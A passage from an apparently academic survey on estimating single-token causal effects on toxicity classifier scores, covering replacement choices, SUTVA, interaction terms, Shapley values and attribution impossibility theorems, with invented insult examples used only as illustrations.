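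RoBERTa and BERT are also very similar ways to replace a token. Both predict likely words from the context, so both may predict an insult after "You are such an", and comparing them can't reveal an error they share. Madhavan and colleagues did not compare sampling with deletion or a fixed word. Switching to either would probably change the scores more than switching between RoBERTa and BERT, given the low correlations that Harbecke and Alt found, although those correlations come from other tasks and from single sentences rather than averages.

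### Replacement in large language models

Recent work on large language models has not settled on a replacement either. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask symbol and asserts that this introduces no artefacts. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) left mask symbols out of their tests on models that write text from left to right, because masking produced degenerate outputs. A study that relies on masks should therefore show that its model can handle them.

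Deleting a token in these models shifts the position of every later token and can change how the text splits into tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by keeping the token and blocking attention to it. Hase and colleagues had found that blocking attention and substituting the mask symbol did the least damage to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely have.

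Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They took explanations that rank tokens by importance, kept the top 20% of tokens, and either deleted the rest or overwrote them with words from other texts. They checked whether the kept tokens preserved the model's prediction better than random selections of the same size. For one Llama model on a reasoning task, the explanation beat the random selections 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% of the time with overwriting. Across seven models and four tasks, the choice changed the conclusion for 5 of 28 explanations based on attention, the weights a model gives to other tokens. Changing 80% of a text is far more drastic than changing one token, so these gaps probably overstate how much the choice matters when measuring a single token's effect.

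*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports, more reassuringly, that its own method remained best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when its benchmark switched from replacing tokens with zeros to using a padding token. However, both fillers are meaningless, so this test has the same limitation as swapping RoBERTa for BERT. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical replacements, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show whether the result would hold under a different replacement.

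Basu and Chakraborty recommend using two kinds of replacement and treating the difference between the results as a measure of uncertainty. This would take little extra computation for a table of toxicity scores, because a fixed word needs only one more classifier run per occurrence of a token. If a token's average effect is high with a fixed word and low with sampled ones, the token is probably either easy to guess from context or common in places where other insults would fit.

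## Defining the causal question: units, contexts and SUTVA

A token's effect depends on the tokens around it. Whether single-token scores therefore violate SUTVA depends on how the units are defined.

SUTVA combines two assumptions, which Donald Rubin put under one name in 1980. The first, no interference, is that a unit's outcome does not depend on the treatments other units receive. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives flu shots as an example that violates this assumption, because people whose friends get the shot are less likely to catch flu. The second is that a treatment has no hidden versions that could lead to different outcomes. "Lowering body mass index" violates this one, since diet, exercise and surgery all lower it and may affect life span differently. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) quotes a later wording by Rubin that covers both assumptions by requiring a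 unit's outcome under a treatment to be the same whatever mechanism assigns the treatment and "no matter what treatments the other units receive".

### Sentences or token positions

If the unit is the sentence, its outcome is f(s) and its treatment is the whole combination of tokens. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* describes designs in which several factors, each with several levels, form many possible treatment combinations, and it treats the interaction between factors as a causal effect to estimate. Two drugs that are harmless separately but dangerous when a patient takes both interact in this sense. This doesn't violate the no-interference half of SUTVA, which only rules out one patient's drugs affecting another patient.

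When a fixed classifier scores each sentence separately, the no-interference part of SUTVA holds because changing a word in one sentence can't alter the score of another.

Suppose the unit is the token position and each position has its own outcome, such as whether annotators mark the word there as abusive. They would probably mark "pig" in "Your wife is a pig" but not in "Your pet is a pig". The outcome at one position then depends on the word at another, which violates the no-interference part of SUTVA.

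Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, work out what happens to average effects in such cases. They write a unit's outcome as yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ), where zᵢ is the unit's own treatment and z₋ᵢ lists the treatments of all the other units. The effect of unit i's treatment is

τᵢ(z₋ᵢ) = yᵢ(1; z₋ᵢ) − yᵢ(0; z₋ᵢ).

Without interference, each unit has a single effect, whatever treatments z₋ᵢ the other units receive. Interference means that this effect can differ for every value of z₋ᵢ, so "the average treatment effect" no longer refers to one number.

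The published formulas for token effects fit the first reading. Madhavan and colleagues define the outcome as the score of the whole sentence, so no token has an outcome of its own. Under this definition, interactions between tokens do not violate SUTVA.

One could still treat token positions as the units by giving every position the same outcome, f(s). The positions would then interfere even in an additive model, because replacing "wife" changes f(s), which is also the outcome for the position of "pig". But the two words don't interact, because the effect of "pig" is the same whatever the other word is. Interference can therefore occur without interaction, and a token's effect on the score varies with its context only if there is interaction.

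The distinction matters because the two diagnoses call for different responses. Someone who diagnoses interference may conclude that the average token effect is meaningless. With sentences as units it is well defined, and the difficulty is that one number covers effects that differ. The remedy is to measure the interactions or to report separate effects for different kinds of context. (Adding up table entries to score a new sentence is another matter. That requires additivity, which SUTVA doesn't supply.)

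Interference causes limited problems even if the units are token positions. Sävje and colleagues define an expected average treatment effect (EATE), which averages the units' effects while holding the other treatments at one assignment, then averages the result over all the assignments the experiment could have produced. They prove that the usual estimates from several common randomised designs approach the EATE in large samples, provided the average amount of interference doesn't grow too fast with the sample. Interference within sentences should meet this condition, because a token in a 20-token sentence can interfere with at most 19 others, however many sentences there are. The usual confidence intervals may still be misleading.

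The EATE depends on how the experiment assigns treatments. For tokens, the dataset has a similar influence because it determines which neighbours a token has. Both choices of unit therefore give an average over contexts that depends on where those contexts came from.

### Where SUTVA can still fail

With sentences as units, hidden versions of the treatment are more likely to violate SUTVA than interference is. They can come from an unstated replacement or from the token itself. For example, a table entry for "black" may average over sentences about paint and sentences about people. If the treatment is just the string of letters, this is only a difference between contexts, because a classifier gives each sentence one score. But if the treatment is naming a group of people, the entry mixes that treatment with other uses of the word. Human readers can also interpret the same sentence in different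 senses.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong et al., 2018) discusses a similar case with longer texts. Suppose researchers want to know how mentioning a candidate's military service affects voters' opinion of the candidate. One biography mentions the service, and another adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. Both are coded as "mentions military service", but voters are unlikely to respond to them in the same way. Egami and colleagues therefore need an additional assumption, which they call sufficiency, that texts with the same coded features produce the same response on average.

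Repeated words create another ambiguity. The formula for a token effect replaces only one occurrence of a word, so "Once a pig, always a pig" still contains "pig" after the replacement. If one insult is enough to push the score close to 1, replacing either occurrence will barely change the score, while replacing both would lower it substantially. Replacing one occurrence of a word and replacing all of them are different treatments, and a paper should specify which one it uses.

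Overlapping tokens can violate the no-interference half of SUTVA, although the units in the known example are entries in a language model's vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word pieces into which it splits text. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much more probable a string such as "hello" becomes when it has its own entry and the model doesn't have to build it from "he" and "llo". The algorithms that build vocabularies rank candidate entries and cut off the list at an arbitrary length, so entries just above and just below the cutoff make a fair comparison. Having its own entry made a string about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million.

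In Lesci and colleagues' study, the units are vocabulary entries, which can interfere with each other. If "hello" has its own entry, "he" appears as a separate piece less often during training. They therefore excluded entries that form part of longer entries, citing SUTVA. This problem doesn't carry over directly to toxicity scores, where the units are sentences. But a lookup table of word pieces has a related problem, because the same piece may be a complete word in one sentence and the beginning of an unrelated word in another, so its average mixes two versions of the treatment.

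Analysts can also create interference by learning the outcome measure from the documents they are studying. Egami and colleagues call this an analyst-induced SUTVA violation and illustrate it with four people who write about politics. Persons 1 and 2 write about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if untreated. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarisation if treated and about immigration if untreated. The analyst reads the responses and then chooses categories for coding them.

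| People treated | Topics the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | morals, immigration |
| 1 and 3 | morals, taxes, polarisation, immigration |
| 3 and 4 | taxes, polarisation |

The measured outcome for person 1 can change when person 3 gets the treatment, even though nobody's writing depends on anyone else's treatment. This is because the categories used to code the writing depend on which topics appeared.

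*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, gives the example of moderators who suspend some users for a day and others for a week, to see which reduces the toxicity of their later posts more. If the analysts learn their toxicity measure from all of these posts, the measure depends on who received which suspension. A different random assignment could then change the estimated effect.

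The same can happen when someone measures token effects on the comments used to train the classifier. Changing a word in one comment and retraining would alter the classifier and therefore the scores of all the other comments. In practice nobody retrains after each replacement, so the results still describe the classifier as it stands, which is all an auditor needs. They are weaker evidence about the word itself, because the classifier may have learned quirks of those particular comments. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the documents, by default in half, then developing the measure on one part and using the other only once, to estimate the effect. An outside classifier gives the same protection only if its training data don't include the sentences under study.

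### What the average means when effects vary

Suppose a dataset contains sentences like "You are not human" and sentences like "You are not stupid", and the replacement for "not" is "really". In the first kind of sentence, "not" makes the remark more insulting. In the second kind it makes the remark less insulting. Let the token effects be +0.6 and −0.2. (The numbers are invented.) If p is the share of sentences like "You are not human", the average token effect is

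0.6p − 0.2(1 − p) = −0.2 + 0.8p.

| Share like "You are not human" | Average token effect of "not" |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.12 |
| 25% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.52 |

As with "pig" earlier, the token's average effect depends on the mix of sentences, and here even its sign changes. An average effect is therefore defined only for a token and a particular mix of contexts. Applying a score from one dataset to another assumes that the mixes are similar or that the effect hardly varies across contexts. In language models, too, the ranking of words can change with the set of prompts.

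The textbook shows that an overall effect is always the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by each subgroup's share. So if a word raises the score in every kind of context, its average effect is positive in every dataset, whatever its mix of contexts. A reversal like the one in the kidney-stone data can happen to co-occurrence scores, but not to a true average of causal effects.

Schomaker describes the same issue in terms of regression. If a model includes an interaction between a treatment and a characteristic L, the treatment's effect is β₁ + β₂L, which varies with L unless β₂ is zero. In the example, L is 1 for sentences like "You are not human" and 0 for the others, β₁ is −0.2 and β₂ is 0.8. Leaving out the interaction term biases the estimate of the average effect, while including it gives a separate effect for each value of L instead of an average.

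Schomaker considers separate effects useful for one or two characteristics, such as pregnancy, but sees little sense in further dividing patients by age, region and marital status. This advice seems reasonable for tokens too. An analyst could report one average for comments that address someone directly and another for the rest. Continuing to divide the comments would eventually leave a single sentence in each group, with nothing to average.

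### The dispute over conjoint experiments

Political scientists have argued over a very similar average. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between hypothetical candidates whose attributes, such as age and profession, vary at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, wanted to find out which components of such a complex treatment matter, which classical survey experiments can't show. Their measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the effect of changing one attribute averaged over the values of all the others. Egami and colleagues apply it to texts:

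AMCEₖ = Σ E[Y(Zₖ = 1, Z₋ₖ) − Y(Zₖ = 0, Z₋ₖ)] × m(Z₋ₖ).

Here Zₖ records whether the text has feature k, and Z₋ₖ is the combination of its other features. The sum runs over all such combinations, weighted by m. If the features are tokens, this is very close to an average token effect. The main difference is that the analyst chooses the weights in the AMCE, while the weights for token effects come from whatever sentences are in the dataset. A reader can therefore ask what the AMCE weights are and whether they are realistic, but a lookup table of token effects doesn't record the weights behind them.

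In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022), Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik object that the AMCE can be positive for an attribute that most voters dislike, if the minority who like it feel strongly enough. Similarly, if 40% of the sentences resemble "You are not human", the average effect of "not" is +0.12, even though the word lowers the score in the other 60%.

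In *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) reply that the AMCE is a meaningful way to aggregate individual preferences, in theory and in practice, for any distribution of the attributes.

Whether to average a word's effects across contexts or count how often they are positive depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how much replacing the word would lower a dataset's total score needs the average, while a moderator who wants to know whether the word usually makes a comment worse needs the share of contexts in which its effect is positive. Both are computed from the same token effects, so storing the share, or the whole distribution, with the average would take almost no extra effort.

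### An effect on the treated

The name "average treatment effect" is also slightly wrong for the published quantity. An average treatment effect compares what would happen if every unit received the treatment with what would happen if none did, but Madhavan and colleagues average only over sentences that already contain the token. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect on the treated.

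The two can differ a lot, because people don't put words into sentences at random. In an invented example of 1,000 sentences where "pig" would fit, the word raises the toxicity score by 0.75 in insulting contexts and by 0.05 in harmless ones.

| Sentences | Insulting contexts | Harmless contexts | Average effect of "pig" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that contain "pig" | 90 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 900 that don't | 100 | 800 | 0.13 |
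| All 1,000 | 190 | 810 | 0.18 |

The published formula would give 0.68. This is the right figure for the word's average contribution in the contexts where people actually use it, but it would be a badly wrong prediction of the word's effect in a new context. A language model in training may use a word in contexts where the dataset's writers never did, so a penalty based on the average could be far too large or too small.

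Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, make this choice explicit. They divide a text into the feature of interest, a, and everything else, c. The isolated effect of the feature is

τ* = E[Y(a = 1, c) − Y(a = 0, c)],

where c follows the same distribution P* in both terms. The analyst has to choose P*. If it is the distribution of c in the whole corpus, the result is the isolated average treatment effect. If it covers only texts that have the feature, the result is the isolated effect on the treated. CFL's formula corresponds closely to the second choice.

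That choice makes sense because an effect over the whole corpus is meaningful only if every context could occur both with and without the feature, a condition that Lin and colleagues call overlap. This condition fails for most words, since "pig", for example, has no sensible place in most sentences. An effect on the treated requires only that the contexts containing the word could also occur without it. Even this weaker condition comes close to failing for "hot" in "hot air balloons", where BERT assigned almost no probability to any other word.

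Lin and colleagues contrast the isolated effect with a natural effect, in which the rest of the text varies along with the feature. Funny film scripts also tend to be cheerful, so the natural effect of humour includes some of the effect of cheerfulness. Sävje and colleagues describe a similar quantity for units that interfere with one another, and note that it can differ from zero even if no unit's own treatment has any effect. A token's co-occurrence score can likewise differ from zero even if the token itself has no effect.

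### Readers in place of a classifier

A classifier can score both versions of a comment independently, but a person who has rated the original will still have it in mind when rating the edited version. In the textbook's terms, the same person on two occasions counts as two experimental units, and each has one potential outcome that nobody observes.

Researchers therefore have to compare different readers, and often different texts. Lin and colleagues point out that randomly assigning texts to annotators, a common practice in language research, removes confounding from outside the text but not from other features within it. To adjust for those features, the analyst needs a numerical summary of everything in the text except the feature of interest, and anything the summary omits can bias the estimate. A richer summary omits less but makes the presence of the feature easier to predict, which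 weakens the overlap. Lin and colleagues derive a bound on the bias that reflects both problems.

In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) distinguish the property that a writer intends, such as politeness, from what the reader perceives and from the label that a classifier assigns. They prove that, with a suitable adjustment for the rest of the text, using the classifier's label in place of the reader's perception shrinks the estimated effect without changing its sign. This holds if the classifier is better than chance and the property has an effect in the same direction in every text.

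This result doesn't help with token scores. The direction of a token's effect can change with its context, as it does for "not". More importantly, Pryzant and colleagues use the classifier to measure the treatment, while token methods use it to measure the outcome. Let h(s) be the average harm rating that readers would give a sentence, and let e(s) be the classifier's error, so that f(s) = h(s) + e(s). Then

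f(s) − f(s′) = [h(s) − h(s′)] + [e(s) − e(s′)].

The token effect equals the effect on readers only if the classifier makes the same error with and without the token. A classifier that raises its toxicity score too much when the word "Muslim" is present violates this condition.

### Fixed and regenerated continuations

Even with a classifier, an analyst cannot always hold the rest of the text fixed. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of removing "Mr." from a sentence, which may also require changing "he" and "his" to keep the sentence coherent. If the analyst leaves the pronouns alone, the classifier scores an odd sentence, but changing them too means measuring the joint effect of all the edits.

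With text that a language model generates, the question comes up at every token, because the model chooses each token in the light of the earlier ones. Madhavan and colleagues include this in their causal graph, where each new token depends on all the previous tokens and on random noise. If the model had written a different word, it would probably have continued differently. Their formula for token effects nevertheless keeps the later words as they were. Here is an invented example:

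| Text | f(s) |
|---|---|
| My boss is a pig and I hope he suffers | 0.90 |
| My boss is a doctor and I hope he suffers | 0.50 |
| My boss is a doctor and works most weekends | 0.02 |

With a fixed continuation, the effect of "pig" relative to "doctor" is 0.40. If the model writes a new continuation after "doctor", the effect is 0.88. The 0.48 difference comes from the later words that "pig" made more likely. In Schomaker's terms, these words are mediators, variables through which a treatment affects the outcome. Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

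A single new continuation is only one random draw, so a proper estimate has to average over many, for the original token as well as for its replacement. Let V(x₁ … xₜ) be the average score of the finished text when the model continues from the tokens x₁ to xₜ. If the replacements are the tokens that the model itself might have chosen, with their probabilities, the effect of xₜ is

V(x₁ … xₜ) − V(x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

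When we add these effects up over the whole text, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the score of the finished text minus the average score of the model's responses to the prompt. The effects therefore don't count interactions twice, as effects with a fixed continuation can. However, how they divide the blame depends on the order of the words and on how likely the model is to produce each continuation. If the model seldom completes "Your wife is a" with an insult, "pig" gets nearly all the blame. But if it nearly always does, the average score has already risen before "pig", so the earlier words get most of the blame.

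The fixed version suits a finished comment, where the other words are already written, and an audit of a classifier. The regenerated version is more useful to a developer who wants to know where a model's output went wrong, although it requires sampling many continuations at every position. CFL trains models that generate text using effects measured with the fixed version on sentences from existing datasets. Measured this way, a harmless phrase that tends to lead a model into abuse will have an effect near zero. The training can still work because the abusive words that follow are themselves penalized, but these effects don't identify the phrase that led to them. *FORGE* uses a fixed text to pick the token and a regenerated one to decide whether to keep the repair.

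## How interactions distort single-token scores

People make mistakes when they add up token effects to score a sentence or treat a word with zero effect as harmless. Splitting the score into interaction terms shows where these mistakes come from and how large they can be.

### Counting an interaction more than once

Let N be the set of tokens in a sentence, each with one fixed replacement. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the classifier's score when the tokens in S stay and the rest are replaced. Then v(N) is the score of the original sentence, and v(∅) is the score with every token replaced.

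The interaction term m(S) is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the terms of all the smaller sets inside S, including the empty set:

m(S) = v(S) − Σ m(T), summed over all T inside S except S itself.

So m(∅) is v(∅), and a single token's term is v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, the definition gives the four-score formula that produced 0.70 for "wife" and "pig". Game theorists call m(S) a Harsanyi dividend, and statisticians call the decomposition functional analysis of variance (ANOVA). *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses this link to compare dozens of attribution methods.

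The terms add back up to the score, because v(T) is the sum of m(S) over every S inside T. Removing token i therefore cancels every term that doesn't involve i and leaves

v(N) − v(N without i) = Σ m(S), summed over all S that contain i.

Now add up these effects for all the tokens. Each term m(S) appears once for every token in S, so it appears |S| times, where |S| is the number of tokens in the set. The true total, v(N) − v(∅), contains each term only once. The sum of the token effects therefore misses the true total by

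Σ (|S| − 1) m(S), summed over all non-empty S.

The sum of the single-token scores counts each single-token term once, as it should, but counts each pair's term twice and each triple's term three times. For "Your wife is a pig", the excess is 1.45 − 0.75 = 0.70, which is the interaction term.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that recognises a study room by the score 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. With all three present, the score is 5. Removing only the book lowers it by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2. These effects add up to 9, which is 4 more than the score, because the 2 points that depend on all three objects are counted once for each object.

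Deng and colleagues prove that two methods that replace one input at a time count interactions in this way. One uses a fixed replacement, and the other averages over sampled replacements, as the CFL formula does. Sampling can change the size of each term but not how many times it appears in the sum.

Sampling replacements to fit the context can also create interaction terms that do not come from the classifier. Fumagalli and colleagues show that if the replacements depend on the features that remain, even an additive function has non-zero interaction terms whenever its features are correlated. They tested this on a function of three features, adding a fourth that did not affect its output. When all four were highly correlated, the irrelevant feature looked as important on its own as each of the other three. Fixed replacements are therefore better for testing whether a classifier combines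 words.

Averaging over many sentences doesn't generally cancel the error. Suppose we build a lookup table from a dataset and score the same sentences by adding up table entries. If no word occurs twice in a sentence, the average of these scores equals the average of the summed token effects, because each table entry is the mean of that word's effects. The average score is therefore wrong by the average of Σ (|S| − 1) m(S). That average can be zero if positive and negative interactions balance, but the scores of individual sentences will still be wrong.

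### Three ways for two words to combine

The direction of the error depends on how the words combine. In the three cases below, the score is 0 when both words are replaced.

| | First word only | Second word only | Both words | Removal effects | Sum of effects | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic only with both words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Toxic with either word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
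| Second word negates the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first case is an extreme version of "Your wife is a pig". A table that stores an effect of 1 for "wife" will penalise the word in harmless sentences about weddings.

"You stupid idiot" is close to the second case, because either insult is enough for a high toxicity score. Replacing either word leaves the other insult, so both effects are near zero. Singh and colleagues label a token toxic if masking it lowers the score by at least 0.5, so their rule would mark neither word. Adding insults can thus lower the effect of each one, and some of the most abusive comments in a dataset may have the smallest token effects.

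The same failure occurs outside text classification. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among language-model agents that work as a team. In one case, a method that considers combinations of agents gave the three agents 3, 11 and 0 points, while removing one agent at a time gave them 0, 8 and 0. When the agents could fully substitute for one another, considering combinations gave each agent 14/3 points, while removing one at a time gave them all zero.

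"You are not stupid" illustrates the third case, with "really" as the replacement for "not" and "tall" as the replacement for "stupid". The effect of "stupid" is zero because "You are not tall" is just as harmless. "Not" gets −1, which makes it look protective, although it would have no effect in a sentence without an insult to negate.

An effect of zero can therefore mean that a word doesn't matter, that another word would do the same harm without it, or that something else in the sentence cancels its effect, so a zero alone doesn't show that the word is harmless.

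The pair's interaction term is +1 in the first case and −1 in the other two. For pairs, a positive term indicates synergy and a negative one indicates redundancy or negation. This interpretation does not hold for larger sets. If any one of three insults is enough to make a sentence toxic, each pair has a term of −1, but the triple has a term of +1, which corrects for the overlap among the pairs.

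An interaction term of zero is also ambiguous, according to *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024). The paper assumes that two inputs make four non-negative contributions: one unique to each input, one that either could supply (redundancy) and one that needs both (synergy). But only three measurements are available, one for each input alone and one for the two together. The interaction term equals synergy minus redundancy, so it is zero both when neither exists and when they are equal.

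### Shapley values

One obvious repair is to divide each interaction term equally among the tokens involved. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game:

φ(i) = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all S that contain i.

Equivalently, the Shapley value can be defined by starting with every token replaced and restoring the original tokens one at a time. A token's Shapley value is the change in the score when that token is restored, averaged over all possible orders. Each term now enters the sum exactly once, so the Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the study-room example, the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each, for a total of 5.

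Two words can be added in only two orders, so a word's Shapley value is the average of its effect on its own and its effect when the other word is already there. The second effect is the removal effect.

| | Word | Effect on its own | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic only with both words | either | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Toxic with either word | either | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second word negates the first | toxic word | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
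| | negator | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

The totals are now correct at 1, 1 and 0, but the first two cases can no longer be told apart. A moderator who sees a Shapley value of 1/2 for each of two words can't tell whether deleting one of them would make the comment harmless or change nothing. An additive classifier that gives each word 0.5 would produce the same values, but deleting one word would then halve the score.

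The two columns that go into the average separate the cases and take much less computation. As Fumagalli and colleagues note, a token's effect on its own and its removal effect each need only two scores, while exact Shapley values need the score of every subset, which means more than a million scores for a sentence of 20 tokens. In longer sentences, though, both effects can still miss a token's contribution. Suppose a comment is toxic whenever it contains at least two of three particular words. In a comment with all three, each word has an effect of zero on its own and a removal effect of zero, although its Shapley value is 1/3.

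Fumagalli and colleagues computed all three measures for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". A sentiment model gave it 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a baseline of 0.54. Although "but" lowered the score on its own, its Shapley value and removal effect were both positive because it interacted strongly with "bad" and "enjoyable". This makes sense because readers give less weight to criticism that comes before "but". Someone who saw only the Shapley value would think "but" was a mildly positive word.

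Other methods divide the interaction terms differently. Deng and colleagues argue that a fair method should give each token all of its own term and divide each interaction term fully among only the tokens involved. Shapley values and integrated gradients both do this, but Shapley values split an interaction term equally, while integrated gradients split it in proportion to each input's power, so x₁ gets two thirds of a term like x₁²x₂. A simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient leaves out interactions. It isn't surprising, then, that the methods give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

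### What Shapley values leave out

Two models can behave differently and still have identical Shapley values. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃. When all three inputs are 1 and their averages are 0, both models return 3 and every Shapley value is 1. But raising x₂ a little changes the second model's output twice as much as the first's.

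A Shapley value of zero can also be misleading. Kumar and colleagues describe an invented admissions rule that scores an applicant as g + d − 2dg, where g is gender and d is department, each coded as 1 or −1. For an applicant with g = d = 1, gender adds 1 when the department is unknown and subtracts 1 when it is known. These effects average to zero, so gender has a Shapley value of zero even though it affects the decision.

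They found the same pattern in a decision tree trained to detect whether an office was occupied. A light reading of 320 raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown but lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known to be 10. The Shapley value of light was close to zero.

Their remedy is to report what the Shapley value leaves out. Let ∇ᵢv be a list of how much the score changes when token i joins each subset of the other tokens, with zeros for the steps at which any other token joins. The method looks for a second set of subset scores, vᵢ, whose own list of changes ∇vᵢ comes as close as possible to ∇ᵢv. The Shapley residual rᵢ is the remainder:

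∇ᵢv = ∇vᵢ + rᵢ.

The residual is zero exactly when token i adds the same amount to every subset, meaning it doesn't interact with any other token. Kumar and colleagues summarise the residual by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), scaled so that results are comparable between experiments. When the residual is long, the token's effect depends strongly on which other tokens are present, so its Shapley value alone may be misleading.

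The summary doesn't show what kind of interaction is present. For two words, every entry in the residual is plus or minus a quarter of the interaction term. The residuals in the first two cases above therefore have the same length and differ only in their signs, so the summary cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy any better than the Shapley value can. The calculation also requires every subset, which in practice limits it to 20 or 30 tokens.

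In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove more generally that Shapley values can answer every question about a class of models only if no model in the class has interactions. This suggests training an additive model on the same task as a check. If it matches the original model's accuracy, the Shapley values are probably trustworthy. Enouen and Liu report that the accuracy gap between the two models is usually small for tabular data and very large for images and language.

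### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether attributions can show how a model would respond to a change in one feature. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on baseline inputs. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the attribution it would get by itself. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

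Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of possible models is flexible enough, no test based on such attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing. In the proof, they fix any behaviour near the input, then change the model's behaviour farther away until the attribution takes whatever value they want. Two models that respond in opposite ways to a slight increase in the feature can therefore have the same attribution.

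This is a worst-case result, so they also ran experiments with ten neural networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case, at predicting the direction of a change and at finding features the model was sensitive to. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

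The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover incomplete methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can detect sensitivity to very small changes, a task at which complete and linear methods may fail. The theorem also assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a token that is either present or replaced has only two. For such tokens, the two-word cases are enough to show that a Shapley value doesn't determine the removal effect, because a value of 1/2 is compatible with an effect of either 1 or 0.

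They recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations of the model: in one of their examples, about 20,000 are needed to test ten features for sensitivity and find more than 90% of the cases with no false alarms. Testing a single token against a chosen replacement takes two. If the question is what would happen to this sentence with another word in that position, the token effect is the answer, and none of these theorems contradicts that.

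Ranking words by importance has a different limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete now means that it ranks every pair. The proof is four lines long, and the computer program Lean has checked it. Suppose two insults nearly always appear together, and two equally accurate classifiers rely on different ones. A ranking faithful to each classifier must change between classifiers or leave the two words unranked relative to each other. This is less of a problem for an auditor studying one particular classifier than for someone using the classifier to find out which of the two words does the harm.

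### The 0.25 bound

Under a theorem by Madhavan and Wadhawan, the average effect of a spurious correlate, such as "Muslim", can't exceed 0.25. This seems to offer some reassurance about single-token scores.

They define â(w) as the share of sentences containing the word w that are toxic. Their proof then scores each sentence by the largest â of any word in it. It uses two assumptions:

1. The replacement word has a lower â than the worst word in the rest of the sentence.
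2. Whenever a sentence containing the spurious correlate is toxic, some other word in it has a higher â.

Let p be â(w) for the spurious correlate. A share p of the sentences containing it are toxic. In these, another word sets the maximum both before and after the replacement, so the effect is zero. In the remaining share, 1 − p, the word can have set the maximum itself, but replacing it can't lower the score by more than p. Therefore

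ATE(w) ≤ p × 0 + (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p) ≤ 0.25,

since p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half.

The proof is correct and doesn't need the first assumption, because a replacement worse than the rest of the sentence would raise the altered sentence's score, which could only make the effect smaller. The result depends only on the second assumption and on scoring by the maximum.

The proof requires only that a higher-scoring word accompany the word in toxic sentences, so it can apply to a slur as well as to a harmless word. Suppose a slur appears in 10 sentences, 8 of them toxic, and each toxic sentence also contains a word with a higher score. The slur's effect in those eight sentences is zero. In the other two, it sets the maximum at 0.8, and replacing it lowers the score to 0.1, an effect of 0.7. The average effect is 2 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.14, well under the bound.

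The bound gets tighter as such a word becomes more reliably toxic. If 99% of its uses are toxic, its average effect can't exceed 0.01, and any effect it does have comes entirely from sentences the raters considered harmless.

The cause is redundancy. If two words have scores a and b and the baseline is zero, taking the maximum gives them an interaction term of max(a, b) − a − b, which is the negative of the smaller score. This term is never positive, so the theorem describes a classifier that never scores a combination of words higher than its highest-scoring word.

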